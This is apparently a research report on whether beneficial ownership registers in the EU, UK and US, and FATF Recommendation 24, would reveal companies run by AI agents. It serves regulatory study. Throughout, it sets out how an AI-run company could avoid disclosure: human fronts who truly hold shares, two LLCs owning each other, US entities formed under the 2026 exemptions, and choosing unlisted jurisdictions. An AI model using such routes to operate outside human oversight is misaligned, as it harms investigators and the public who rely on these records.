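In the simplest case, someone owns an entire company and lets an AI make every decision. That person remains its beneficial owner in all three systems. The control tests would lead to the same result, because they largely concern who has the power to decide, even if that person doesn't use it. In the UK, for example, a right to exercise significant influence is enough even if the person never exercises it.

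The register also would not show when an owner handed the business over to an AI. EU companies must report changes to their ownership information within 28 days, but letting an AI take over does not change the owner's name, stake or legal rights, so the company would have nothing to update.

When an AI uses a human front, who counts as the owner depends on what the front holds. Suppose an AI pays someone to become a company's sole shareholder and vote as it says. If a human gave those instructions, the shareholder would be a nominee. The US rule excludes from its definition of a beneficial owner an individual who acts as a nominee or agent "on behalf of another individual", so the company would name the person giving the instructions instead.

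Read literally, the exclusion for someone acting on behalf of another individual does not cover a person fronting for an AI, because an AI is not an individual, so the person fronting is the beneficial owner. UK law treats a nominee's shares as held by the person the nominee holds them for, but an AI is not a person who could hold shares. The EU regulation requires nominees to disclose who instructs them, but defines that party as a natural person or a legal entity.

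A company could therefore name a front truthfully, because that person does own the shares and the law recognizes nobody else who could own them. This weakens LoPucki's argument that an algorithmic entity would have to admit what it is or commit fraud. Fraud would still be necessary if the front did not hold the shares, or if the form required a statement about who actually made the decisions. An AI could also instruct the front through another company. Because that company would be a legal entity, the EU's nominee rules would apply, and the front would have to disclose that company's beneficial owners. If it had none, this would probably be hard to explain.

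A front who is only a manager goes on the US form as a senior officer, because holding the position is enough. In the EU, the same person would usually be listed under the senior manager fallback, though a manager with wide legal powers might arguably have control. Under UK guidance, being a director, even the sole director, does not by itself amount to significant influence or control. A UK company with nobody else to name would tell Companies House, the registrar, that it has no person with significant control.

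If an invented "Miranda Evans" owns a company on paper, an honest filing would leave her out and name whoever is left, which might be a human criminal or nobody. The definitions of beneficial owner do not help in this case, because the problem is whether the named person exists.

A company without a human owner may still have human managers. If it has no human managers either, for example because two LLCs own and manage each other, nobody meets any of the three definitions. A company in the EU would have to state this and explain why.

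| Case | EU filing | US filing | UK filing | Would an honest filing show that an AI decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating owner | The owner | The owner and any human senior officers | The owner | No |
| Human front who holds the shares | The front | The front | The front | No |
| Human front who is only a manager, with no human owner | No beneficial owner; the front as senior manager | The front | Nobody | No, but the EU and UK filings would show that an owner is missing |
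| False identity | Any real owner, or nobody | Any real owner or senior officer, or nobody | Any real owner, or nobody | Only if the remaining case would |
| No human owner or manager | No beneficial owner, with a reason | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly in the EU, if the reason mentions it |

None of the three systems requires a company to disclose whether an AI makes its decisions, so an honest filing can at most show that a human is missing. If a human owner has delegated the decisions to an AI, the filing would name that owner and would not show that anything was missing.

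A person's legal connection to a business can matter more here than their control over it. Foundations have no owners, but in the EU the beneficial owners of a foundation that resembles a trust include its founders, the members of its management and supervisory bodies, its beneficiaries and anyone else who controls it. A founder who hands such a foundation to an AI and has no further involvement is therefore still a beneficial owner, while the founder of Bayern's LLC who does the same is not, unless they keep some control over the program.

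### When there is nobody to name

FATF's fallback exists because a bank that cannot find an owner still needs a human to contact, and the senior manager is usually the best available. But people may later mistake the manager for an owner. Knobel points out that high thresholds already have this effect on listed companies and investment funds. Hardly anyone owns more than 25 percent of them, so the only person recorded is a manager or chief executive.

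Listing a senior manager as the beneficial owner would be a worse mistake for an AI-run company. Imagine that two LLCs own each other, an AI makes their decisions, and each has hired the same human manager to sign documents. If the register lists the manager as the beneficial owner, each company looks like a small business with one proprietor. Readers would have a reason to look further if the register instead listed the manager as a senior managing official because nobody owns or controls the company.

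The US rule makes the mistake almost unavoidable. A senior officer is automatically a beneficial owner, so FinCEN expects every company to report at least one person with substantial control, even when nobody meets the ownership threshold. Companies mainly report each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and an identity document, so an investigator could not tell from the form why that person is listed. A chief executive who owns none of the company and takes instructions from an AI would look the same as one who owns all of it. Some commenters had asked FinCEN to collect the size of each person's stake and whether they held it directly, but FinCEN replied that the Corporate Transparency Act limits what it can require.

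A US bank may learn more about a company than the federal database would show. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence* (2018), a separate rule requires banks to collect information on the people, "if any", who hold 25 percent of a company, and on one person with managerial responsibility. Because banks collect the two separately, they can see when a company has a manager but no large owner. Some commenters on the 2022 rule urged FinCEN to copy the bank rule's control test because it was simpler. FinCEN chose to collect the names of everyone with substantial control, which produces more names but mixes managers with owners.

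The EU regulation distinguishes beneficial owners from senior managers. A company that has "exhausted all possible means" of finding a beneficial owner must state either that it has none or that it could not determine who they are, and must justify the statement. It must also give the details of all its senior managing officials, who are the executive members of its management body and the people who answer to that body for day-to-day management. A directive adopted alongside the regulation (European Union, 2024) requires the central register to hold both the statement and the managers' details.

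A company may report that it has no beneficial owner, or that it searched for one and could not determine who it was. An AI-run company might find the second statement more convenient, because it could blame an uncooperative foreign shareholder without admitting that the shareholder has no humans behind it either. But the company must keep records of the steps it took to find an owner and give them to the authorities on request. An investigator could then check whether the shareholder refused to answer and, if so, who had written to it.

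A statement of this kind is poor evidence by itself of anything unusual if many ordinary companies also have to make one. A restaurant owned by five friends with 20 percent each would have no beneficial owner under the 25 percent threshold, unless one of them controlled it in another way. It would file the same statement as an AI-run company, with a different reason.

A small company's failure to identify any human behind it might still be a useful signal, because most small companies should have few layers of ownership to search. According to Knobel, close to 80 percent of UK companies are held by a natural person either directly or through only one other company. That figure does not show how many have an owner above 25 percent, since a simple company can have five equal owners. A registrar could also separate the restaurants from the rest by reading the reasons companies give, provided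 those reasons are specific.

A company could avoid declaring that it has no beneficial owner by giving a hired person enough shares to qualify as one. Suppose companies X and Y own each other, and an AI makes the decisions for both. If X gave the person 25 percent of its shares and left the other 75 percent with Y, it could truthfully name them as a beneficial owner. In the EU, X would still have to describe its ownership structure, including Y's 75 percent, so a careful reader might notice that the person owns only a quarter of X and that X and Y otherwise own each other.

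## The international standard: FATF Recommendation 24

A definition of ownership is of little use in a country that doesn't require companies to disclose their owners. LoPucki expected rules against algorithmic entities to fail until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them. The closest thing to a worldwide disclosure rule is Recommendation 24, one of the 40 recommendations in FATF's standard, which is not a treaty. Governments write their own laws to meet it, and FATF and its regional partner bodies grade the results.

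### What countries have to do

Until 2022, the Recommendation called for "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls companies, in the wording that CFATF's *Recommendation 24* preserves. (CFATF is FATF's Caribbean partner body.) A country could meet this with a single source, such as the records that banks keep on their customers. FATF tightened the text in March 2022, after two years of review. Countries must now take what Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023) describes as a "multi-pronged approach", which combines several sources. An interpretive note attached to the Recommendation lists them:

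- The company itself must find out who its beneficial owners are and share this information with the authorities and its bank.
- A public body, such as a company registry or tax authority, must hold the information too. A country can use something other than a register if it gives the authorities efficient access, but it can't simply rely on records that already exist.
- Countries must add other sources, such as banks' customer records, where the authorities need them to work out who the owner is.

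The Recommendation does not require countries to open their registers to the public. But according to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24*, public authorities must have access to ownership information when they award contracts.

The note also requires the information to be adequate, accurate and up to date, and defines each term. CFATF's *Verification of Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024) explains that adequate information is enough to identify the beneficial owners and "the means and mechanisms" by which they exercise control. Information is accurate if someone has verified the owner's identity and status using reliable, independent sources. To be up to date, it must reflect any change within a reasonable period, and the note gives one month as an example.

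A register that met all three requirements would distinguish owners from managers, as the EU's rules do, but it still would not reveal a delegating owner. An AI that controlled a group of companies could also transfer one of them several times within the month allowed for updates, leaving the register several owners behind.

FATF also restricts bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so no list of shareholders can show who owns them. Countries must ban new bearer shares and require existing ones to be converted into registered shares or held by a regulated institution. FATF's definition includes "similar instruments without traceability". This could matter for AI, because software cannot hold a paper certificate but can hold the cryptographic key to a digital token. If a token gave ownership of a company to anyone with the key, it would arguably fall under the ban.

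Countries can choose to require nominees to disclose their status and the identity of the person who instructs them, to license nominees and make them keep records of whom they act for, or to ban nominees altogether. Licensing would affect professionals like the two mass directors LoPucki found, because a licensed director who had only received emails would have to find out who was sending them. But FATF defines the party giving instructions as an individual or a legal person, so its nominee rules have the same gap as the EU's when the instructions come from an AI.

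### How FATF grades countries

FATF judges countries through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other governments study a country's laws, visit it and write a report for FATF's members to adopt. The report grades technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance is whether the country has the laws that each recommendation requires, and the possible grades are non-compliant, partially compliant, largely compliant and compliant. Effectiveness is whether the system works, and the assessors grade it as low, moderate, substantial or high on each of eleven "immediate outcomes". Company ownership is part of Immediate Outcome 5.

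The two grades can be far apart. A country could pass an excellent register law and do well on technical compliance, even if its register is full of invented owners and the police never consult it. FATF's 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* found that 52 percent of assessed countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 percent were effective in practice. Mondaq's *FATF Report Best Practices On Beneficial Ownership For Legal Persons* summarizes a 2019 FATF report, which found that more than half of 25 assessed members fell short.

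These figures are old and measure countries' performance against the weaker text. The International Bar Association's *Tracking FATF compliance in North America* explains that FATF has since begun a fifth round of evaluations, with a shorter cycle and more emphasis on results. FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 and on the United States in October. Most countries have yet to go through the new round, so there is no worldwide pass rate for the revised Recommendation. The 9 percent figure is probably the right starting point for estimating how many registers could help with AI-run companies, since a law that isn't applied in practice will not reveal a front or an invented owner.

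A country with poor grades must report back to FATF on its progress. If its problems are serious enough, FATF may also put it on one of two public lists. The milder one is the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to it in February (FATF, 2026). Four countries, including Bulgaria and Monaco, left it on October 30, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The other list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two and for extra checks on customers and transactions linked to Myanmar.

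These lists affect private companies because banks use them. FinCEN tells US financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when they review their own policies, and the European Commission identifies high-risk countries for the EU. A company from a listed country can therefore expect more questions when it opens an account, whether a person or an AI runs it.

### The United States

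The United States has received three different grades for Recommendation 24 in ten years. In 2016, FATF praised the overall system but described "serious gaps" in access to ownership information (*United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*). In 2024, after the Corporate Transparency Act took effect, FATF raised the technical grade by two steps (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*). FATF then lowered the grade in the evaluation it published on December 1, 2026.

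| Year | Technical compliance with Recommendation 24 | Effectiveness on company ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Largely compliant | Not reassessed |
| 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

The standard had become stricter by 2026, which may explain part of the drop. But the assessors also objected to how the United States had narrowed its reporting rules (report quoted in Pycraft 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). When they visited in March 2026, US companies were already exempt, and foreign companies did not have to report owners who were US persons. The assessors wrote that the United States had not shown that this reduced scope was proportionate to the risks, and that the exemption for US persons lacked a clear risk-based justification. They also found no checks on the information that companies submitted.

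The narrowed rule covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies. The first figure is annual and the second is a total, but even if all 11,667 were new companies each year, a decade of filings would cover fewer than 120,000.

Other parts of the US system do little to fill the gap. Most states do not ask who owns a company when it forms, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The FATF assessors also rated the supervision of businesses outside finance Low, because lawyers, accountants and company formation agents have no comprehensive duties under anti-money-laundering law. An AI agent that forms a Delaware company may therefore not have to name an owner to the state, to FinCEN or to the firm that files the papers. The company's bank might be the first business with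 a legal duty to ask who owns it.

The assessors accept that US authorities can identify beneficial owners in complex investigations, but found that they lacked a systematic way to spot companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking and sanctions evasion. So the police might well find the humans behind an AI-run company once they had a reason to look, but they would be unlikely to get that reason from ownership data.

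FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, the stricter of its two tracks for reporting back, and gave it three years to carry out a list of actions. These include making information on the owners of domestic companies available to federal authorities in good time and removing the exemption for US persons. But FinCEN made the exemptions permanent in August, after the assessors' visit, and FATF has no power to overrule it.

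The United States is under enhanced follow-up, but FATF has not put it on the grey list. It scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes, and according to Pycraft, the Treasury presented the report as recognition that its system works. FATF considers US ownership transparency poor, but a US company still comes from an unlisted country. For an AI that wanted to avoid questions, that could make it more useful than a company from a secretive country that every bank treats with suspicion.

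### What FATF has said about AI

FATF has written about AI agents and synthetic identities, but mainly as tools for human criminals. Its *Horizon Scan*, published in December 2025, defines AI agents as "autonomous systems capable of making decisions and taking actions without human intervention". It warns that criminal organizations could use them to run fully automated money laundering with minimal human oversight. The agents might find weak points in the financial system and reroute payments to avoid scrutiny.

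The evidence on false identities is more concrete. Authorities in one country told FATF that criminals had combined details from stolen documents with those of suspects to make "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In another case, fraudsters registered cryptocurrency wallets with synthetic identities, which made it harder for investigators to find the wallets' beneficial owners. Neither case involves a false entry in a company register, but an identity that can deceive a bank might also deceive a registrar, since registrars often do fewer checks.

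FATF also describes several scenarios and says some come from real cases. In one, software recruits and manages hundreds of people who lend their names to bank accounts, and AI agents move money between those accounts. The scheme uses deepfakes to pass identity checks. This comes close to an AI hiring human fronts, although human criminals are still in charge and the people front for accounts instead of companies.

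The paper discusses companies formed by AI only briefly. FATF considers it "conceivable" that people evading sanctions could use an AI agent to set up shell import-export firms with fake records, in places where few businesses check their customers. It adds that "AI-generated shell company networks" could mislead or delay the police. The paper does not discuss who the beneficial owner would be if an AI ran such a company for itself. It never mentions Recommendation 24 and relies instead on Recommendation 15, which requires countries and regulated businesses to assess the risks of new technologies.

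A separate FATF paper on online fraud comes a little closer to connecting beneficial ownership with AI. According to AMLP Forum's *FATF warns that cyber enabled fraud is becoming a major global driver*, the paper includes ownership transparency among the tools against fraudsters, some of whom use deepfakes. But the aim is still to find the human behind the fraud.

Recommendation 24 already requires governments to assess how criminals could misuse the types of company that their laws allow. If Delaware created its proposed artificial intelligence company, for example, the US could examine that form in a risk assessment without waiting for FATF to revise the text.

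### Forming in one country and trading in another

A common standard matters because the weakest register could attract companies from everywhere if AI makes it easy to find. In one *Horizon Scan* scenario, a sanctions-evasion specialist at a small company formation firm uses an AI system to study the laws of many countries and rank the best routes around their controls. FATF adds that criminals' bots could search mutual evaluation reports for weak jurisdictions. A human adviser might know a handful of countries well, but an AI agent could compare nearly all of them and repeat the comparison whenever a law changed.

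Recommendation 24 limits this by giving duties to the country where a company trades as well as the one where it was formed. A country's authorities should be able to find out who owns a foreign company if it presents a money laundering risk and has "sufficient links" to the country. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* criticized the consultation draft for leaving this term undefined and argued that any business link should be enough. The final note lets each country decide what counts as sufficient based on risk, but suggests tests such as whether the company has a branch, significant business activity, local staff, real estate, tax residence or a continuing relationship with a local bank.

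A business like Andon Market would meet several of these tests even if a foreign company owned it, because it rents a shop and employs people. An online store with a local bank account would probably meet one. The hardest case would be an AI-run company that sold software to local customers for cryptocurrency and had no office, staff or bank account in the country. Its sales might count as significant business activity, but the authorities would have to find out about them.

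Even when the link is clear, the host country may depend on the home country to learn who owns the company. FATF expects countries to respond quickly when foreign authorities ask about ownership, which would help the police in LoPucki's cross-border example. But the home country may not have collected this information. Suppose German police ask the United States who owns a Delaware company that an AI agent formed this year. The company never had to report its owners to FinCEN, so the best source may be a bank that asked about them when it opened the company's account.

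## Which companies must report: the United States from 2021 to 2026

If an AI agent had formed that Delaware company in the spring of 2024, the German police would have had a better chance. The company would have had 90 days to report its beneficial owners to FinCEN, and the Corporate Transparency Act lets a US agency search FinCEN's database on behalf of foreign police. The Act is still law, but the Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting.

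### The register that opened in January 2024

Congress passed the Act on January 1, 2021, and FinCEN's reporting rule took effect three years later. The rule applied to corporations, LLCs and other entities created by filing a document with a state or an Indian tribe, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) gives the original deadlines. Companies formed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025 to report, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30 days.

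Companies formed from 2024 on had to name up to two "company applicants" as well as their beneficial owners. Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that one is the individual who files the formation document and the other, if several people are involved, is the individual mainly responsible for directing the filing. When an AI agent did the paperwork, the applicant might have been easier to find than the owner. Software is not an individual, so the report should have named whoever directed the agent, though it is less clear whether that was the customer who gave the instruction or someone at the company formation service.

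The public could never read the database. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) lists who may have access: state and local police, financial regulators, banks that have the company's consent, and federal agencies that work on national security, intelligence or law enforcement. An agency must first sign an agreement with FinCEN about how it will protect the data.

Few agencies ever used the register. Six federal law enforcement agencies joined a pilot program, but two withdrew in the summer of 2025 and the FBI's agreement lapsed in February 2026. In August 2025 FinCEN was handling requests from 22 more federal agencies, but by March 2026 it had completed only one agreement. FinCEN officials attribute the low number of searches to the lawsuits and the changes in the rules. However, searches fell sharply in October 2024, two months before the first nationwide injunction, so there was probably another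 cause as well. The United States therefore has little experience of how a full register would work in ordinary investigations, let alone in one involving an AI.

The Act exempts 23 kinds of entity, mostly because another authority already supervises them, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). They include banks, insurers, listed companies, public utilities and tax-exempt organizations. Large operating companies are also exempt, because FinCEN considers them less likely to launder money. To qualify as one, a company needs at least 21 full-time employees, premises in the United States and annual gross receipts above $5 million.

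An AI-run company would rarely have enough employees to be exempt. Andon Market's two full-time workers would leave it 19 short, even if the shop employed them itself. Under the 2024 rule, an automated trading business with three employees and $500 million in receipts would have had to report, while a chain of garden centers with 25 employees and $6 million in receipts would not. This test would have kept highly automated companies in the register as they grew, though Congress presumably wasn't thinking of AI when it wrote it.

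Some other exemptions could have let an AI-run company avoid reporting. A subsidiary is exempt if certain kinds of exempt company wholly own or control it, so a large retailer could have put an AI in charge of a subsidiary with no staff without having to report it. Tax-exempt organizations file annual returns that name their officers and trustees, but GAO points out that some states let an organization serve as a trustee. The return of a charity with such a trustee might not name any human who controls it.

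### From injunctions to a permanent exemption

Small businesses challenged the Act before most companies had filed. A federal court in Alabama held it unconstitutional in 2024 and blocked its enforcement against the group that had sued. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Survives Early Enforcement Challenge* (2024) reported that Judge Michael Simon in Oregon refused to suspend the Act that September. He found the business owners unlikely to prove that it violated their privacy rights or exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce.

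Neither of these rulings affected other companies. Two orders from federal courts in Texas did:

- On December 3, 2024, the court in *Texas Top Cop Shop* barred the government from enforcing the Act anywhere in the country. The Supreme Court suspended that order on January 23, 2025.
- On January 7, 2025, the court in *Smith* suspended FinCEN's reporting rule nationwide. It lifted its own order on February 18.

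FinCEN then gave most companies until March 21 to file. But on March 2 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or US companies, and on March 26 FinCEN published an interim rule that exempted them.

The interim rule contained two exemptions. FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States under a clause of the Act that lets the Treasury exempt additional kinds of entity. It used an older power in the Bank Secrecy Act to excuse foreign companies from naming any beneficial owner who is a US person. Because the exemptions rest on different legal powers, a court could in theory uphold one and reject the other.

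The courts continued to consider whether Congress could require these reports. On December 16, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Alabama, ruled that the Act is constitutional. In June 2026, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act. They argued that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

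FinCEN's final rule, which took effect on August 14, 2026, made both exemptions permanent and added some smaller ones. For example, foreign companies no longer have to name company applicants who are US persons. The rule has no end date, but as Debevoise notes, the Act remains valid law, so a future administration could write a broader rule.

### How many companies still have to report

Estimates of how many companies remain range from under 12,000 to 124,000, partly because they count different things.

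| Estimate | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, 2022 | 32,556,929 | Companies with a duty to report under the original rule |
| FinCEN, March 2025 | About 20,000 | Foreign companies expected to comply in the first year of the interim rule |
| FinCEN, March 2025 | 11,667 | Companies a year, on average |
| GAO, June 2026 | About 124,000 | Companies still covered after the interim rule |
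| FinCEN, August 2026 | About 28,000 | Foreign companies with a duty to report under the final rule |

The two figures from March 2025 are compatible. FinCEN also expected about 5,000 new companies to file their first report in each of the first three years, and averaging all of these over three years gives the lower figure:

(20,000 + 3 × 5,000) ÷ 3 = 11,667

Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025) therefore put the number at just under 12,000 companies a year on average. GAO's 124,000 is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It may include companies that FinCEN did not expect to comply, which the figure of 20,000 left out.

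The best current figure for companies that must still report is 28,000, because FinCEN produced it most recently and after a year of filings. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*, another law firm's summary, reports that only about 13,000 of these companies had filed by the end of 2025. Most of the others were probably late, because companies registered before the interim rule had to file by April 25, 2025. Even with GAO's much higher figure, more than 99.5 percent of the companies that the original rule covered are now exempt.

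### Two companies under the old and new rules

Suppose Dana, a US citizen, forms a Delaware LLC in March 2024, owns all of it and lets an AI agent run it. Under the rule then in force, the LLC has 90 days to report its own details, Dana's details and those of the company applicants, on a form that doesn't mention the agent.

The report becomes more useful if Dana later follows Bayern's steps and withdraws, leaving the LLC without members. The LLC would have 30 days to update its report, but there might be nobody left who cared to do it. Dana's name would then stay in the database, and although the entry would be out of date, it would lead investigators to the person who set up the program and could explain how it works. FinCEN made a similar point in 2022, when it said that information from a company's creation gives insight into its original owners. That information may be the most useful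 thing a register could hold about a company that no longer has a human owner.

If Dana forms the same LLC under the 2026 rule, it files nothing with FinCEN, whoever owns it and whatever runs it.

In the second example, two Americans own a Cayman Islands company that registers to do business in Ohio. Under the 2024 rule, the company had to name both of them. It still has to file, but Aschettino explains in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* that a foreign company with only US owners gives just its own details. These are its legal and trade names, main US address, country of formation, first state of registration and tax number.

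The table adds a third company, also from the Cayman Islands and registered in Ohio. It and another company own each other, and it has no human managers.

| Company | Report under the 2024 rule | Report under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC run by an AI, owned by Dana | Company details, Dana, applicants | None |
| Cayman company with two US owners | Company details, both owners, applicants | Company details, any foreign applicant |
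| Cayman company with no human owner or manager | Company details, applicants, no owner | Company details, any foreign applicant |

Under the 2024 rule, the third company would have stood out, because FinCEN expected every company to report at least one person. Under the 2026 rule, its report looks much like the second company's. A foreign company can now leave American owners out of its report, so naming no humans may not arouse the suspicion LoPucki expected. FinCEN also cannot check from the report whether the omitted owners exist. An AI that controlled the third company would no longer need a front or an invented owner for this filing.

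### The Treasury's reasons

The Act requires the Treasury to collect information that is highly useful to the authorities while minimizing the burden on companies. The Treasury argues that the original rule put too much weight on collecting useful information.

FinCEN estimated in 2022 that companies would spend $21.7 billion in labor on initial reports in the first year, or about $670 per company on average, and $3.3 billion in each later year. Updates would cost another $1 billion in the first year and $2.3 billion in each later year. FinCEN was still defending broad reporting when it published these estimates, so it had no reason to exaggerate them. Most of the companies affected are small businesses, and the Treasury considers the vast majority of them legitimate.

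The Treasury can exempt a class of companies only if it finds that their reports "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" against crime. It made both findings, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing. According to Aschettino, the Treasury also argues that investigators can get ownership information from banks or by subpoena.

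The Treasury kept foreign companies in the register because it considers them riskier. Congress had restricted some of the 23 exemptions to entities without foreign owners. A 2018 FATF report also found that most of the shell company cases it analyzed involved a company in a foreign jurisdiction. Foreign companies must already file papers with a state. They are excused from naming US owners, which spares Americans the paperwork.

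Small businesses also objected to the database itself. *Major Win for Main Street* (2025), a statement by the small business lobby NFIB, called the reporting rule "unconstitutional and invasive" and welcomed FinCEN's promise to destroy the data. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the final rule would relieve law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". Of the 118 comments FinCEN had received on the exemptions, 40 supported them, 28 opposed them and 50 were neutral.

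### The states' lawsuit and the deletion of records

On October 27, 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn the interim and final rules. Illinois and Oregon led the suit. Delaware and Nevada joined, although Delaware charters many of the companies that the rule exempts and Sharman had formed an anonymous corporation in Nevada.

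According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the states argue that FinCEN violated the Corporate Transparency Act, skipped required steps, failed to give a reasonable explanation for its decision, and did not properly consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. They also argue that the administration violated the separation of powers and its constitutional duty to carry out the law. In their view, Congress decided that companies should report, and an agency cannot use its power to make exceptions to exempt 99.9 percent of them.

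The outcome may depend largely on whether companies formed in the United States count as a "class of entities". In ordinary English, they do. But if the Treasury can exempt a class that large, Congress had little reason to write 23 exemptions for banks, utilities and others, because the Treasury could exempt nearly all of those entities anyway. This seems to be the states' best argument, though a court could decide that the statute's words are broad enough to allow the exemption.

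The states also say the rule makes it harder for their own investigators to follow money, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. Some prosecutors agree. *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, quotes Nelson Bunn of the National District Attorneys Association, who called ownership reports an "indispensable tool" against cartels, traffickers and online scammers. Because the database saw so little use, Bunn's comment reflects what prosecutors expected from it more than what it achieved.

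The weakest part of the Treasury's case is its finding that reports from 32 million companies would not be highly useful. In the interim rule, FinCEN acknowledged that it had not yet been able to do the quantitative analysis needed to value the lost information, and that its earlier estimates were "partially speculative". That uncertainty could support either side, but it gives little basis for the Treasury's finding.

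The distinction between foreign and domestic companies is also easy to get around. FACT Coalition's *FACT Comment on CTA Interim Final Rule* (2025) quotes Lauren White, a partner at the law firm Haynes Boone, who said that the vast majority of foreign companies doing business in the United States form a US entity. A foreign money launderer, or an AI agent whose operator is abroad, can do the same without filing a beneficial ownership report, since states generally do not restrict foreign ownership and the formation process is the same for foreigners and residents.

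GAO recommended in May 2026 that the Treasury identify ways to address the risks created by the exemptions, but the Treasury disagreed. Major rules normally take effect at least 60 days after Congress receives them, but the final rule took effect within two days. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) concluded that the exception FinCEN had relied on did not apply. However, FinCEN had invited comments on the interim rule and answered them in the final one, and the same analysis noted that the Supreme Court has accepted this approach before. The exemptions themselves will therefore be harder to challenge on the ground that the public had no say in them.

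The deletion of existing records is a separate dispute. FinCEN's database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, of which foreign companies had filed only about 15,000. FinCEN plans to remove the information on US companies and their owners all at once. It will also remove information on anyone else it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because their report lists a US passport or driver's license. It will post a notice when it has finished, but will not notify companies individually. Resnikoff and colleagues explain that information on US persons in reports filed after February 10, 2027 will stay in the database.

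The states say that deletion would violate federal record-keeping rules and could destroy evidence of unsolved crimes. They also complain that FinCEN announced it without warning or a chance to comment. The claim that there was no warning is doubtful, because FinCEN had said publicly in September 2025 that it would destroy the data. But the risk to evidence is real, because if an AI agent bought a shelf company formed in 2024, the company's old report might be the only federal ownership record of the people who had set it up.

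The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. When Sidley published *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it could not establish whether FinCEN had already begun. The court appears not to have ruled on that request by early December 2026, and the exemptions remain in force. If the states win after the deletion, US companies might have to report again, but the government would have to collect millions of reports a second time. The Supreme Court could also make the suit irrelevant by agreeing to hear a challenge to the Act and striking the Act down.

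### What the United States still collects

Banks are the main remaining source of ownership information for most US companies. FinCEN's 2016 rule still requires them to identify the large owners of a new business customer and one person who manages it. Banks used to do this every time a customer opened an account, but FinCEN eased the rule on February 13, 2026. They now need to do it only when a customer opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. Mondaq's *FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* lists FinCEN's reasons, which include industry complaints about the burden.

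As a result, a bank may not learn that a company's founder has left. If Dana opened the LLC's first account and then withdrew from the company, the bank might open five more accounts for the LLC without asking again who owns it. The bank could still notice if the LLC began to behave differently, but Dana's departure would cause no such change if an AI agent had run the business from the start.

The Treasury's argument for exempting US companies relies heavily on these bank records, and the February order made them less likely to be current. The records are scattered among banks, so investigators must first find out which bank a company uses. A company that deals only in cryptocurrency might not have a bank. The American Bankers Association says that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of risky companies, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). FinCEN must now revise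 the bank rule to fit the narrower register, and the government's regulatory agenda sets a March 2027 target for a proposal.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has a little information on owners. A company that applies for a federal tax number must name one "responsible party" on Form SS-4 and give that person's identification number. IRS officials told GAO that this is the only tax form designed to collect any information on beneficial owners. The requirement still applies, but the form doesn't require a company to list everyone who owns or controls it.

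State records vary widely. GAO cites a 2024 survey by the National Association of Secretaries of State, which found that 30 states required the names and addresses of an LLC's members or managers. Most states ask corporations for the names of officers or directors, but very few ask for shareholders. A manager's name might lead police to a person acting as a front, but it would not show who owned the company.

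A few places require companies to report their large owners. Alaska requires corporations to name anyone who holds at least 5 percent of their shares, and Kansas applies the same threshold to members of an LLC. Washington, D.C., requires companies to name anyone who owns more than 10 percent of the company or controls it. But GAO found that the District also accepts a company as a beneficial owner. Two LLCs that owned each other could therefore complete the form truthfully without naming a human owner.

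Delaware does not collect the names of an LLC's members or managers, but it requires the LLC's registered agent, the local firm that receives its legal papers, to keep the name of a contact person. Since 2019, registered agents have also had to take steps to verify the identity of the customer who forms a company, including checking government lists such as the Treasury's sanctions list. For an LLC like Dana's, the registered agent's file might be the only record in Delaware that leads to a human being.

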